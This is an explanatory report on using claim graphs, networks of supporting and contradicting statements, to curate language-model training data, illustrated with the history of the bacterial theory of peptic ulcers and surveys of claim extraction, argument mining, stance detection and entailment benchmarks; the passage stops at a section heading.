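# Automated claim graphs as a curation tool for alignment training data

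## What a claim graph is and why one might curate training data with it

A claim graph is a network in which each node is a claim, a single statement that a reader could judge true or false without seeing the text it came from. Each edge joins two claims and records that one supports or contradicts the other. Many claim graphs also store sources, so a reader can trace a claim back to every page that makes it. Researchers have built such graphs to search scientific papers and to answer questions from documents that disagree. A newer idea, still mostly a proposal, is to use the graph's scores to choose which texts a language model (a program that learns from text to produce text) should learn from and how much each text should count. The curator is the person, company or state that runs this process and decides what the graph covers, which sources count as trustworthy and how to use the scores.

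A small claim graph on the cause of peptic ulcers, which are sores in the lining of the stomach or upper intestine, might have four nodes:

- A: Excess stomach acid causes peptic ulcers.
- B: Drugs that reduce stomach acid heal most peptic ulcers.
- C: A bacterium living in the stomach causes most peptic ulcers.
- D: Bacteria cannot live in the human stomach.

A support edge runs from B to A because B gives a reason to believe A. A contradiction edge joins C and D because they cannot both be true. A and C are harder to classify. Strictly speaking, they are compatible, because a bacterium might do its damage through acid, but a hurried reader would mark them as contradictory. Whoever builds the graph has to decide how to label this pair, and the later scores depend on that decision. *ArbGraph* (2026), which describes a system for answering questions from conflicting documents, uses only support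 and contradiction edges. Other systems add relations, such as one claim extending another.

Suppose a corpus, or collection of texts, gathered in 1985 has fifteen pages that name a cause for ulcers. Of the twelve that blame stress or acid, five reprint one textbook, five reprint another, and two are independent work. The other three, each by a separate team, report a bacterium. The page counts are invented, but the dispute was real, and the bacterial explanation was right. Counting pages favors the wrong answer by 12 to 3, and counting independent origins still favors it by 4 to 3.

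### How text shapes a model

In pretraining, a model learns to predict each next word in an enormous body of text. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce its loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the word that followed. Suppose all fifteen ulcer pages contain the words "The main cause of stomach ulcers is", and let *p* be the probability the model puts on stress or acid. The total loss on those pages is −12 log *p* − 3 log(1 − *p*), which is lowest at *p* = 12/15, or 0.8. A real model's predictions also depend on wording, context and everything else in the corpus, but repetition matters so much because every page adds to the loss in the same way, whether or not its claim is true.

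Fine-tuning continues the training on a far smaller set of prompts with model answers, often written by people or by another language model. The loss is the same but now applies to the answer. If the person who writes the answer to "What causes ulcers?" looks it up in one of the two textbooks, the model learns to give that textbook's view in the confident tone of an assistant.

Preference training uses pairs of answers to one prompt, with one answer marked as better. A common method fits a scoring function *s* so that the probability that answer *a* is marked as better than answer *b* equals σ(*s*(*a*) − *s*(*b*)), where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The developer then trains the model towards answers that score higher. In preference training, a handful of judgements can outweigh a great deal of pretraining text, so who or what makes them matters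 a lot.

Alignment training data is text, from any of the three stages, that somebody has selected to shape what a model believes, values and does. A curator can act on it in several ways. Filtering removes an example. If the curator deletes all but one reprint of each textbook, the ulcer pages split 4 to 3 and the best *p* falls to 4/7, about 0.57. Weighting keeps every page but multiplies its contribution to the loss by some number. A weight of one fifth on each reprint also gives 0.57. Tagging keeps the page and attaches a label, such as "disputed", which the model learns to associate with the text. With preference pairs, the curator can use a claim's score to rank one answer above the other.

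### Why judge claims at all

Developers already discard most of the text they collect, but rarely because it is false. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, ran a sample of Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages, through the filters used to build a prominent open dataset. Some of these filters remove pages that are not in English, are excessively repetitive, or contain fewer than two occurrences of common words such as "the" or "of". After these and similar rules, deduplication and a final quality classifier, 2.1% of the text was left.

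Quality classifiers are weaker tests of truth than their name suggests. The best known is the one for FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. It imitates the scores of a language model that follows written instructions, which are reprinted in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz, 2026). A page earns up to five points for qualities such as relevance to school subjects, coherence and clear writing. Correctness is not one of the criteria, so a well-written textbook chapter that wrongly explains ulcers as the result of worry could score very well.

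Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz also had a language model rewrite 100,000 web pages in the style of Wikipedia, telling it to keep every fact and add none. The average FineWeb-Edu score rose from 1.19 to 1.49, and the score of one chatty review of a cup of tea rose from 0.52 to 2.76. At a cut-off of 3, the change in style alone moved roughly 5% to 7% of pages from rejection to acceptance across the three classifiers they tested.

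*Edu-QuRating* (Garrod, Ince and colleagues, 2026) is the nearest thing to an exception. It describes a pretraining filter with an explicit score for factual accuracy. The researchers gave GPT-4.1-mini pairs of short excerpts and asked which was better on correctness, precision, internal consistency and the absence of unsupported claims. They then trained a smaller model on these preferences to score individual texts, using the same logistic formula as preference training, and applied it to 322 million documents. The filter kept only documents above the median on each of accuracy, engagement and teaching structure, about 16% of the total. Small models trained on these documents did slightly better than a baseline on average across nine tests, with one training run each.

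This is a real step towards curating for truth, but GPT-4.1-mini looked nothing up. A high accuracy score means that the text resembles what GPT-4.1-mini would call accurate. A model trained on textbooks from 1985 would presumably have given higher scores to text that agreed with them, even where they were wrong. Each document's score is also an average over its passages, so one bad claim among many good ones can have little effect on it. Oddly, the accuracy scores of preschool materials fall into two clusters. Garrod and colleagues suspect that the cause is fairy tales, whose falsehoods nobody would want to correct.

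A claim graph could allow finer curation. It would put the stress claim and the bacterium claim side by side, link each to the pages that make it, and let the curator see that ten pages trace back to two books. Whether this is worth the effort depends on how much falsehood a corpus contains and how much of it a model absorbs. Mohri and colleagues expect that a model that reads "The capital of France is Copenhagen" often enough will learn the wrong capital. They consider false text more dangerous than junk, which had little effect on the large models in their experiments.

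Their findings on quantity, though, are a serious argument against curating data for this purpose. They searched Common Crawl for pages relevant to exam questions in four subjects and had a language model classify the results. For astronomy, an average of 2.03 documents supported the correct answer and 0.14 refuted it. For world religions, the average number of refuting documents was zero. Supporting pages were at least ten times as common as refuting ones in every subject, which suggests that models can already learn exam facts fairly well from uncurated web text.

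But exam questions are a favourable sample, because examiners pick questions with settled answers and people who write web pages learned from much the same books. Repeating the exercise on the ulcer corpus would give 12 pages for the wrong answer and 3 for the right one. The case for a claim graph therefore rests mainly on questions whose answers are contested or about to be overturned, where its scores are also hardest to get right.

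### What happened to the ulcer theory

In 1979 Robin Warren, a pathologist in Perth, Australia, noticed spiral bacteria in samples from inflamed stomachs. He and Barry Marshall, a trainee in internal medicine, announced the finding in two letters to *The Lancet* in 1983. Their fuller paper of 1984 covered 100 patients, and all 13 with ulcers of the duodenum, the upper part of the intestine, carried the bacteria. As Thagard (1997) recounts in *Ulcers and Bacteria II*, Warren and Marshall conceded in the paper that "cause-and-effect cannot be proved in a study of this kind" and called a link to ulcers probable. Marshall then swallowed a culture of the bacteria and fell ill, which was good evidence about stomach inflammation but not about ulcers, because antibiotics cured him before one could form.

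That was roughly the state of the evidence in 1985. A trial that ran from that year to 1987 changed it. Ulcers healed in 92% of the patients whose infection had gone and in 61% of those who still had it. In 1994 a panel convened by the US National Institutes of Health recommended antimicrobial drugs for infected ulcer patients. In 2005, the year Marshall and Warren won the Nobel Prize, *23 years of the discovery of Helicobacter pylori* (Ahmed, 2005) described the bacterium as an established cause of the disease.

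The popular story of two outsiders against a closed-minded profession is partly true. The Australian Gastroenterological Society rejected Marshall's submission in 1983, *The Lancet* received negative reviews of the 1984 paper, and microbiologists were much more welcoming than stomach specialists. But Thagard calls the evidence of the mid-1980s "meager". Kimball Atwood, writing for Science-Based Medicine, defends the doubters more warmly, noting that treatments that neutralised or suppressed acid healed over 90% of ulcers, against about 30% on placebo. The ulcers usually came back when treatment stopped, which looks like a clue now, but claim B in the small graph above was true and did support claim A.

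*Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease* (Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann, 2021) disputes the usual account of earlier ulcer research. In that account, a bacterial theory was flourishing until 1954, when the gastroenterologist Eddy Palmer examined 1,180 people and found no bacteria, a result that stopped the research for decades. Radomski and colleagues analysed the English-language literature of the preceding decade and concluded that researchers had already dropped the theory. They also found that many doctors of the period thought ulcers had several causes acting together, including acid and stress. A claim graph that treats the debate over what causes ulcers as acid against bacteria simplifies it before any scoring starts.

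A curator in 1985 would not have been foolish to give the claim about the bacterium a low score. It seems fairer to expect a claim graph to have kept the three pages in the corpus, with a modest score that the later trial could raise, than to have identified the correct explanation that year.

### From text to training data

The full process has five steps: extract, link, check, score and act. Extraction turns prose into separate claims. For example, a passage about how anxious people get ulcers and milk soothes ulcers yields two claims, which may need different treatment.

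Linking merges different wordings of the same claim and draws the edges between claims. A large collection has too many pairs to compare them all, since 2.4 million claims make nearly 3 trillion pairs. *ArbGraph* compares only claims whose numerical representations are similar enough, then keeps only the edges that pass a confidence threshold.

An edge can show that two claims conflict without showing which is wrong. Xu, Lin and colleagues (2024) faced this problem in *SPARSECL* when they used a contradiction finder to clean a corpus they had deliberately corrupted. On one test set, the method cut the corrupted share of the top ten search results from 44% to 2%, but they had to supply a true version of each passage for comparison.

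Checking is meant to fill that gap by retrieving evidence for a claim and labelling the claim as supported, refuted or lacking enough evidence. For the ulcer corpus, the evidence would come largely from the same textbooks. Scoring then combines what is known about a claim into a number, which may depend on how many sources repeat it, who those sources are and how well it fits with other claims. In 1985 all of these would have favoured the claim that acid causes ulcers. Before filtering, weighting, tagging or ranking the data, the curator also needs a rule for turning claim scores into a decision about a whole document, answer or preference pair.

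Automatic claim extraction and linking have improved considerably. In *Towards an Argument Mining Pipeline Transforming Texts to Argument Graphs* (2020), the researchers knew of no automatic procedure for linking statements into complex graphs, and their baseline attached every statement to the text's main claim. For *AskChem* (2026), Yan, Martiniani and colleagues extracted 2.4 million claims from 147,000 chemistry papers and linked some of them with 171,342 edges. A team member checked a sample and found the relation correct in 143 of 146 decidable cases. However, the graph is sparse, since that many edges can connect at most one claim in seven. *Reading Between the Citations* (2026) describes a smaller network of 8,260 claims from 127 papers on a single topic in computer vision. These graphs support search, question answering and analysis of the literature.

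Training research has used parts of the process without the graph. *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) describes models fine-tuned on text filtered claim by claim. Garrod and colleagues trained on documents chosen partly for accuracy, without extracting or linking any claims. Xu and colleagues mention training as a use for their cleaned corpus but measured only search. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a language model trained on data selected using a full claim graph.

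## Extracting claims and arguments from text

To build a claim graph from web pages, an extraction system has to separate the claims in the text and record which ones the author offers as reasons for others. It has to handle sentences that assert several things at once or repeat a falsehood only to deny it. Builders of fact-checking tools want separate claims that they can look up, while researchers in argument mining want the structure of the reasoning. Argument mining is the automatic extraction of claims, premises (statements given as reasons for or against others) and the relations between them.

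### One paragraph, step by step

Suppose that a health magazine printed this invented paragraph in 1985:

> What really causes ulcers? Most doctors believe that bacteria cannot live in the human stomach, but they are wrong. In 1984 two Australian doctors reported spiral bacteria in all 13 of their patients with duodenal ulcers, and they think the infection may cause the disease. If so, antibiotics should cure it. Or we could all just drink more milk.

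An extractor must first find the sentences that assert something a reader could check. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) describes Claimify, a Microsoft system that asks a language model whether each sentence does this, showing it some of the surrounding sentences. The model keeps the sentence, discards it or rewrites it to leave only the checkable part. In the magazine paragraph, it should discard the opening question and the joke about milk. The sentence about antibiotics is harder to classify because it makes a conditional prediction. The extraction rules in *AgenticFinBench* (2026), a test for financial AI agents, exclude all predictions and opinions, but a curator who wants to preserve what people expected in 1985 would keep the sentence, including its "if" clause.

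People find this step hard too. Three annotators marked which sentences in a set of chatbot answers contained factual claims. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, they scored 0.44 when they first practised and 0.72 in the last round.

The next step is to split sentences into separate claims. "Most doctors believe that bacteria cannot live in the human stomach, but they are wrong" makes one claim about doctors and another about bacteria. If the sentence is left whole, it might pass a fact-check on evidence for only one of them, an error that *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) reports for statements with several parts. But splitting has no clear stopping point. Metropolitansky and Larson give the example that California and New York banned plastic bags, which divides into two claims but could be divided further, until one reached "California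 exists". In their comparison, four extraction methods produced between 7,420 and 27,717 claims from the same answers, so any later score that counts claims will depend partly on which extractor the curator chose.

"They are wrong" is unclear out of context, so the extractor has to work out what the pronoun refers to and state the full claim, that bacteria can live in the human stomach. Claimify puts inferred text in brackets, which would give "[The two Australian doctors] think that [infection with spiral bacteria] may cause [duodenal ulcers]". If readers would probably disagree about what a sentence means, Claimify drops the whole sentence. A model may also fill in the names Warren and Marshall from memory. The names are correct, but nothing in the source paragraph supports them.

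*Attributable by Construction* (2026) describes a useful safeguard against unsupported claims. The extractor stores a word-for-word quotation with each claim, and the system discards any claim whose quotation it cannot find in the document. A curator can then trace each remaining claim to its place in the text, but the extractor can still paraphrase a real quotation badly.

After these steps the magazine paragraph has become five claims:

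- Most doctors in 1985 believe that bacteria cannot live in the human stomach.
- Bacteria can live in the human stomach.
- In 1984 two Australian doctors reported spiral bacteria in all 13 of their patients with duodenal ulcers.
- The two Australian doctors think that infection with spiral bacteria may cause duodenal ulcers.
- If infection with spiral bacteria causes duodenal ulcers, antibiotics should cure them.

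Next, the extractor marks which claims are premises for which conclusions. *An LLM-Based System for Argument Mining* (Pirozelli, Rocha and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to find the main conclusion, then the statements that support or attack it, then the statements that support or attack those, and so on. In the ulcer example, the report on 13 patients supports both the claim that bacteria can live in the stomach and the suspicion that they cause ulcers. It is much better evidence for the first, but a plain support edge does not show the difference.

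A sceptical doctor might have replied that the bacteria arrived after the ulcers formed. This reply accepts the report but denies that it shows the bacteria caused the ulcers. Argument theorists call such a reply an undercut, and Pirozelli and colleagues represent it in their graphs by letting an attack point at an inference instead of a statement. A graph with only support and contradiction edges between claims cannot represent it.

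The last step is to merge paraphrases into one node. For example, "Bacteria can survive in the stomach", from another page, should be merged with the second claim on the list. The suspicion that infection may cause duodenal ulcers resembles claim C in the previous section's graph, that a bacterium causes most peptic ulcers. But merging them would delete "may", broaden the claim from duodenal ulcers to peptic ulcers in general, and add "most", so they should stay separate nodes with an edge between them.

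How coarsely to merge claims depends on the graph's purpose. *Inductive Claims Extraction at Scale* (2026) describes a method for finding the main claims in large numbers of tweets. Its instructions ask for the simplest possible wording, without the event that prompted the tweet. One model answer is "Biden is restricting free speech". This is a sensible way to learn which accusations are spreading, but it removes the event, which is the part that somebody could have checked.

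Language models were not very good at comparing arguments in *ArgBench* (Ajjour, Quensel and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 46 argumentation tasks. With a few worked examples in the prompt, the models averaged 0.486 out of 1 on a group of six tasks that includes rating how similar two arguments are and matching arguments to short key points.

### Argument mining and its scores

Argument miners usually divide the work into component detection, which finds the stretches of text that are claims or premises, and relation prediction, which identifies which of these support or attack each other. This division is not standard, however. *Designing and Analysing Argument Mining Pipelines* (Bhargava, Tonelli and Martín-Rodilla, 2026) shortlisted 164 studies and found that the tasks differ in name, function and use, so scores from different papers are often hard to compare.

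People created the data by marking up texts by hand. *AMELIA* (Savingy and Yun, 2025) gathers 19 such datasets. Persuasive Essays, with 402 student essays, and AbstRCT, with 500 medical texts, are among the best known. The original Microtext collection has only 112 very short texts, but its labels are unusually careful. Others cover political speech, such as the US presidential debates from 1960 to 2016.

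To score a system, researchers compare its output with the human markings. Precision (*P*) is the share of the system's findings that are correct, and recall (*R*) is the share of the human markings that the system found. F1 combines them as 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*), which is low if either is low. Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for each label, so a rare label counts as much as a common one. Some researchers count a finding as correct only if it covers exactly the same words as the human marking, while others accept an overlap of 50%.

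Language models score well at extracting claims and premises from tidy text. In *Compact Prompting in Instruction-tuned LLMs for Joint Argumentative Component Detection*, Elguendouze, Hain and colleagues (2026) trained models to reproduce a text with tags around its claims and premises. The best model reached a macro F1 of 0.878 on Persuasive Essays, compared with 0.886 for human annotators. The best score fell to 0.782 on a mixture of essays, presidential debates and informal web discussion.

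Strict matching can make a system look worse than it is. Pirozelli and colleagues scored their system on the same essays, counting a component only if its boundaries matched exactly, and got an F1 of 0.4 out of 100 for finding links. When they supplied the human-marked components, the score rose to 22.9. On AbstRCT, the same change raised it from 20.8 to 51.5. On 42 short arguments from a textbook, where a person compared the graphs and ignored small differences in wording, the system found the main conclusion 92.5% of the time. Statements are rewritten for a claim graph anyway, so a boundary that is a few words off matters less than a missing link.

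Bhargava, Tonelli and colleagues (2026), in *Argument Structure Prediction in Online Conversations*, tested several models on a BBC debate programme, Reddit threads about a US election and a collaborative mystery game. On the BBC debates, one of the best set-ups found argument components with a precision of 0.51 and a recall of 0.64, but links between them with a precision of 0.44 and a recall of 0.22. In the mystery game, its recall for links was 0.08. When a model paired the right two statements, it usually classified the link correctly as support or attack. The main problem was missed links, especially between statements that were far apart. The language models in this test had only 12 to 14 billion parameters, so larger ones would probably do better.

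### Arguments or datasets?

A model that scores well on a familiar dataset may have learned what an argument is, or only what that dataset's arguments tend to be about. Feger, Boland and Dietze (2025), in *Limited Generalizability in Argument Mining*, tested this on 17 English datasets whose sentences people had labelled as arguments or not. From each dataset they took 850 sentences of each kind. They used three standard text classification models, BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT, and WRAP, a similar model with extra training meant to help it recognise arguments on new topics. They trained each model separately on each dataset and tested it on all 17, giving 289 results per model.

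When training and test sentences came from the same dataset, macro F1 averaged 0.79. On unfamiliar datasets, 97% of results were below that average, 62% were below 0.65, and 8% were below 0.5, about what guessing would achieve. The most extreme case was a dataset in which five markers, including "so", "if" and "but", identified arguments. The best model scored 0.96 on it, but no model trained on it scored above 0.63 on any other dataset.

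Feger and colleagues then removed punctuation, function words and connectives such as "because" and "therefore", which together made up about half of every sentence. For example, "They should increase more routes to make people transport more easily" became "increase routes people transport easily". Across the grid, the average score for BERT and DistilBERT fell by at most 0.02, and RoBERTa's did not fall. On AbstRCT, the best score fell from 0.89 to 0.87. A model that recognises arguments by their structure should have done much worse, so these models had evidently been relying on topic words. WRAP lost 0.05, which suggests that it had used structure more.

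Some of the failure comes from the datasets, whose makers define arguments differently, so a model that had learned one definition perfectly would still make errors on another. Training on 16 datasets together and testing on the seventeenth raised the averages from 0.56–0.61 to 0.63–0.66. The classifiers are also small, each trained on about a thousand sentences in the main test, whereas a curator today would use a large language model.

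Pietroń, Tomski and colleagues (2026), in *A Comprehensive Study of LLM-Based Argument Classification*, tested ten large language models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.2, without training them on the task. Each model had to decide whether a sentence argued for or against a given topic or thesis. Those were the only possible answers for Args.me, a collection of arguments from debate websites. For the UKP dataset, which has over 25,000 sentences on eight controversial topics, the models could also answer "no argument". GPT-5.2 was right on 91.9% of Args.me arguments and 78.0% of UKP sentences. Its F1 score on UKP was 77.3, compared with an older BERT result of 57.7. Asking each question in four wordings and taking a vote raised accuracy on UKP to 80.4% for GPT-5.2 and 82.1% for gpt-oss-120b, a smaller open model.

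This is a large improvement, and OpenAI has released stronger models since. Some of the answers still marked as errors are correct. The researchers re-examined 442 sentences about abortion on which GPT-5.2 disagreed with the original labels. Their annotator sided with the model in 87 cases, about a fifth, while the other 355 still counted as mistakes. This was a small pilot on one topic, but it suggests that the highest achievable score on UKP is well below 100%.

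The pattern of the errors is more worrying for a claim graph than their number. The models' most common error was to read a neutral sentence as an argument, and the side they assigned it to depended on the topic. On the death penalty, 43.2% of all errors by the three leading models were neutral sentences read as opposition. On marijuana, the largest group of errors was neutral sentences read as support for legalisation. Pietroń and colleagues suspect that the models learned these associations from their training data. An extractor with this bias would add edges for arguments that no author made, mostly on the side that the model associates with the topic.

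### What gets lost

Hedges are easy to lose, and some systems remove them on purpose. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025), which describes a way to train models to make fewer false statements, includes an extraction prompt with a rule to extract the factual association underlying "may be" and "could be" statements, as long as it is traceable to documentation or common knowledge. Such a rule could turn "may cause" in the magazine paragraph into "causes". The graph would then show the two doctors claiming more than they did, and the extractor's mistake could later lower their score for source accuracy.

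A true claim can become false when its date is left out. "Most doctors believe that bacteria cannot live in the human stomach" may have been true in 1985 but is false now. The *AgenticFinBench* prompt therefore requires the extractor to keep any time, period, unit or currency that the text states. Leaving out other context can matter as much. Metropolitansky and Larson imagine a podcast about electric vehicles in which John Smith supports government regulations. The claim "John Smith supports government regulations" looks complete on its own, but a fact-checker might find that Smith opposes healthcare regulation and mark the claim false. To measure the problem, they fact-checked each claim twice, first as extracted and then with all its missing context restored. For about one in five of Claimify's claims, the restored context changed the verdict or showed that the evidence had been about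 something else.

Writers can use irony and rhetorical questions to make claims without stating them. Pietroń and colleagues traced roughly 1,400 errors to irony and counterfactual reasoning, and another 800 or so to implied criticism. In one case, a writer asked why schools should force students into clothes they dislike, and gpt-oss-120b marked the sentence as no argument. *Peerify* (2026), which tests the checking of claims in peer reviews, filters out rhetorical questions and speculation, which avoids the difficulty but loses whatever they conveyed. Extractors can also produce claims that the writer never made. *DecMetrics* (2025) warns that an extractor that treats everything as checkable will extract examples and hypotheticals as claims, turning "If so, antibiotics should cure it" into "Antibiotics cure ulcers".

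When a text quotes someone, the extracted claim needs a record of who is speaking. *RIGOURATE* (2026), a study of exaggeration in scientific papers, keeps only sentences that state a paper's own findings and excludes those that describe earlier work. For a claim graph, it seems better to keep reported claims and link each one to the person who holds it.

The worst case is a false claim that an author states only to refute. An extractor that missed the refutation would take "bacteria cannot live in the human stomach" from the magazine paragraph and record the page as one more source for it. Debunking articles consist largely of such sentences, so documents that quote falsehoods need special care when scores decide which text a model trains on. The word "but" often marks the shift from the claim to its refutation, and models handle it badly. Sentences built around "but", "although" and similar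 words made up the largest group of errors in Pietroń and colleagues' analysis, about 6,900. In some of these, the model's answer matched the first clause, which the author was conceding.

The Microtext labels separate an author's own points from an opponent's, which an extractor that labels text only as claim or premise does not do. In one text, the author admits that sorting rubbish is annoying, then argues that Berliners should become pioneers in it. The annotators marked the complaint as the opponent's point and as an attack on the conclusion.

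A model may also introduce an error by correcting a statement it knows or believes to be false, without noting the change. The prompt in *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (2026) forbids this and tells the model to copy every claim as written, even an implausible one. That is a good rule for a graph meant to record disagreement, but it is in tension with the need to replace pronouns and restore context.

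Claimify's overall results are more encouraging. About 99% of its claims followed from the source text, and they covered 88% of the checkable details. VeriScore, a rival method, also reached 99% on the first measure but covered only 56% of the details, so it was seldom wrong partly because it left so much out. A language model graded the results, and the researchers disagreed with it on five of the 80 claims they judged themselves. The source texts were answers from Microsoft's Copilot, which are presumably plainer than most of the web. Metropolitansky and Larson did not test political speeches or social media.

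### How errors add up

If an extractor gets each claim right 95% of the time and its errors are independent, it has about a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) of getting all 20 claims in a document right. To get whole documents right 95% of the time, it would need to be right on 99.7% of claims. Real errors are not independent, since one misread pronoun can spoil five claims in a row. At a given accuracy per claim, the more errors cluster in this way, the more documents contain none.

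Most errors may also be harmless. *VetScore* (2026), which checks long answers to veterinary questions, includes a manual review of 120 extracted passages. Eleven had problems, including five whose meaning had shifted slightly. Correcting these eleven changed their scores by 0.07 on average and changed the average score across all 120 by only 0.006.

The harm from extraction errors depends on how the curator uses claims to make decisions about documents. Averaging over a document's claims dilutes a single error. Suppose instead that the curator deletes every document with at least one refuted claim. If extraction independently turns 5% of true claims into false ones, a completely accurate document of 20 claims has a 64% chance of being deleted, and that chance rises with the number of claims.

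Extractors miss a larger share of links than of components, because recovering a link requires finding the components at both ends. In the BBC debates, the extractor found 64% of the components. If its misses were independent, it would have found both ends of only 41% of the links. It recovered 22% of them. On that assumption, missed components account for roughly half the loss of links, in proportional terms.

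Saving money on extraction raises the error rate. In *Peerify*, GPT-5-mini extracted claims with an F1 of 0.915, but the benchmark uses a much smaller model, which scored 0.707, because extraction processes more text than any other step. The smaller model's precision was 0.889, which implies that it missed about four claims in ten. A pretraining corpus is vastly larger than a collection of peer reviews, so the pressure to use a cheaper model would be even greater.

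Random extraction errors partly cancel over many pages, but systematic errors do not. If twelve pages make the same claim and the extractor misses it on one, the graph barely changes. But if all twelve say that something "may" be true and the extractor always drops "may", merging will produce a single node with the claim recorded as certain and all twelve pages listed as sources.

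## Deciding which claims agree and which conflict

Extraction leaves a graph with many nodes and few edges because it records only how each author connected the claims on one page. The 1985 magazine writer and the person who wrote a textbook chapter on stomach acid may never have heard of each other, so a program has to compare their claims and decide whether they agree. It can use stance detection, which compares a whole text with one claim, or entailment classification, which compares one claim with another.

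### Two ways to draw an edge

A stance detector takes a text and a target and returns "favor", "against" or "neutral" (some datasets use "none"). The target can be a thing, such as antibiotics, or a full claim. Given the magazine paragraph and the claim that bacteria cannot live in the human stomach, the detector should return "against". The graph can store that result as an edge from the page to the claim. Stance detection is a useful second check on debunking articles, since an extractor can mistake the falsehoods they quote for the author's own claims.

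An entailment classifier takes two statements, the premise and the hypothesis. It returns "entailment" if the premise makes the hypothesis true, "contradiction" if both cannot be true, and "neutral" otherwise. The order matters for entailment, since "All 13 patients carried the bacteria" entails "Some patients carried the bacteria", but not the reverse. Two claims that entail each other are paraphrases, so the curator can merge them into one node.

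Entailment is much stricter than support. In the small ulcer graph, the claim that acid-reducing drugs heal most ulcers supports the claim that acid causes them, but does not entail it, because a drug can heal an ulcer without affecting its cause. A strict classifier would label the pair "neutral", and the graph would lose the support edge. Most scientific evidence supports a claim without entailing it, so a graph that takes its support edges only from entailment will be fairly good at recording which papers repeat each other's claims but poor at recording which claims are reasons to believe others.

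### How accurate the classifiers are

Li, Ning and colleagues (2026), in *Can Decision Models Understand Stance?*, tested five models on VAST, a set of English texts on many topics, and ZS-CSD, a set of Chinese conversations. They gave the models no training on the task and turned off the language models' step-by-step reasoning, which probably lowered the scores. On VAST, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 was right 78.5% of the time and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 74.8%. A far smaller model that the researchers trained on VAST examples scored 79.3%. So part of the difficulty is probably learning where VAST's annotators drew the line between a mild opinion and none.

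On ZS-CSD, GPT-5.6 had a macro F1 of 78.0 when the target was a noun phrase and 70.7 when it was a claim. All five models did worse on claims, which is a problem for a claim graph because every target in it is a claim. But only 35 of GPT-5.6's roughly 655 errors on ZS-CSD confused "favor" with "against". In the rest, the model misjudged whether the speaker had taken a side at all. A graph built this way would have many missing and surplus edges, but few that mistake agreement for conflict or the reverse.

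The missing edges are unlikely to be a random sample. *SICI* (Niu and Zhang, 2026) rates pairs of texts and targets from 0 to 1 by how much inference they demand, for example because the text is ironic or never names its target. On tweets, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 86% for pairs rated 0.1 to 0.2 to 38% for pairs rated 0.7 to 0.8, while the share of pairs it labelled "none" rose from 1% to 55%. On easier tweets, it typically erred by labelling a tweet as opposed to the target when it wasn't. Niu and Zhang tried 15 remedies, including retrieval from Wikipedia and debates between model instances, but most reduced one kind of error while increasing the other. GPT-4o showed the same pattern. Both models are old, but if newer ones share the tendency, a claim graph will miss indirect criticism more often than blunt criticism.

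The standard benchmarks for entailment are SNLI and MNLI, which covers more genres. One contradictory pair in MNLI is "I knew him and liked and respected him" and "I never knew the man". *Don't Learn, Ground* (2025) gives 94.7% as the best reported accuracy on SNLI. For MNLI, *How Many Examples, and Which Ones?* (Dikaios, Perikos and Hatzilygeroudis, 2026) lists 92.2% for T5, a 2019 model trained on the task, and 81% for the best of five small open models not trained on it. Developers of the largest language models rarely publish scores on either benchmark.

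A classifier can score well on SNLI and still do poorly on harder examples. *Can We Do Interpretable NLI with Graphs Based on Atomic Propositions?* (2026) describes a small classifier that was right on 89.7% of SNLI pairs. On ANLI, a benchmark designed to be hard for models that do well on SNLI, it scored between 28.5% and 33.0%, no better than guessing among three labels. Further training on ANLI raised those scores to between 45% and 58% but lowered the classifier's SNLI score by about 11 points. Larger models do better, but the best of the six tested in *Lost in Inference* (Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues, 2024) still scored below 70% on ANLI's hardest round.

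Madaan and colleagues also read 40 MNLI pairs that the largest Llama 3.1 model got wrong, and found some ambiguity in every one. In one case, 31 of 100 human annotators had chosen the model's answer. For pairs like that, storing a probability on the edge seems better than storing a single label.

### Pairs that only look contradictory

Two true claims can seem to conflict until the reader knows when, where or about whom each was made. A test item in *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* (2026) places an invented researcher, Alvaro Mata, at Cleveland State University in the early 2000s. A second document, dated 2038, marks his 14 years at Macquarie University in Sydney. The two documents are compatible, but a model has to subtract 14 from 2038 to work out that Mata started at Macquarie around 2024. The models in that study relied heavily on surface signals to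 detect conflicts and struggled to combine evidence in several steps.

Differences in population and place can also make compatible claims look contradictory. *BioDivergence* (Hossain, Jennifer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a laboratory threshold for resistance to colistin, an antibiotic. One claim is that it correctly identifies susceptible bacteria in Greek intensive care units, and another is that it misclassifies 30% of resistant bacteria in a Thai study. A standard classifier would mark these claims as contradictory, although both could be right because of differences in bacterial strain and test method.

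Hossain and colleagues built a benchmark of 11,865 pairs of biomedical claims, with 13 categories of possible explanation for a contradiction, such as population, time period and the definition of the outcome. A model they trained for the task had an F1 of 0.40 at recognising contradictions that context explains, and Mistral-7B, an open model, had 0.39 without such training. Both models are small, and the labels are not very reliable. One language model produced most of them, and a model from another family agreed with its labels on 64% of pairs, a kappa of 0.20, where 0 is chance agreement. The scores are therefore weak evidence of how a strong model would do.

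Different definitions are even harder to detect, because claims often leave them out. In 1985, one doctor could have written that acid-reducing drugs cure ulcers and another that they don't. Both would have been right if the first meant that the sore heals and the second meant that it comes back.

A general rule can also be compatible with an exception. People still believe that birds fly after hearing that penguins do not. *Are LLMs classical or nonmonotonic reasoners?* (2024) found that every language model it tested agreed significantly less with such generalisations after seeing an exception. *Penguins Don't Fly* (2022) reports that earlier work on entailment had mostly left out reasoning about generalisations and their exceptions. The claim that a bacterium causes most peptic ulcers is compatible with the claim that aspirin causes some of them, but if an extractor has dropped "most",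 a classifier may well report a contradiction.

A curator can reduce these errors by storing the date, place and population with each claim and including them in the classifier's input, but only if the extractor kept those details.

### Too many pairs

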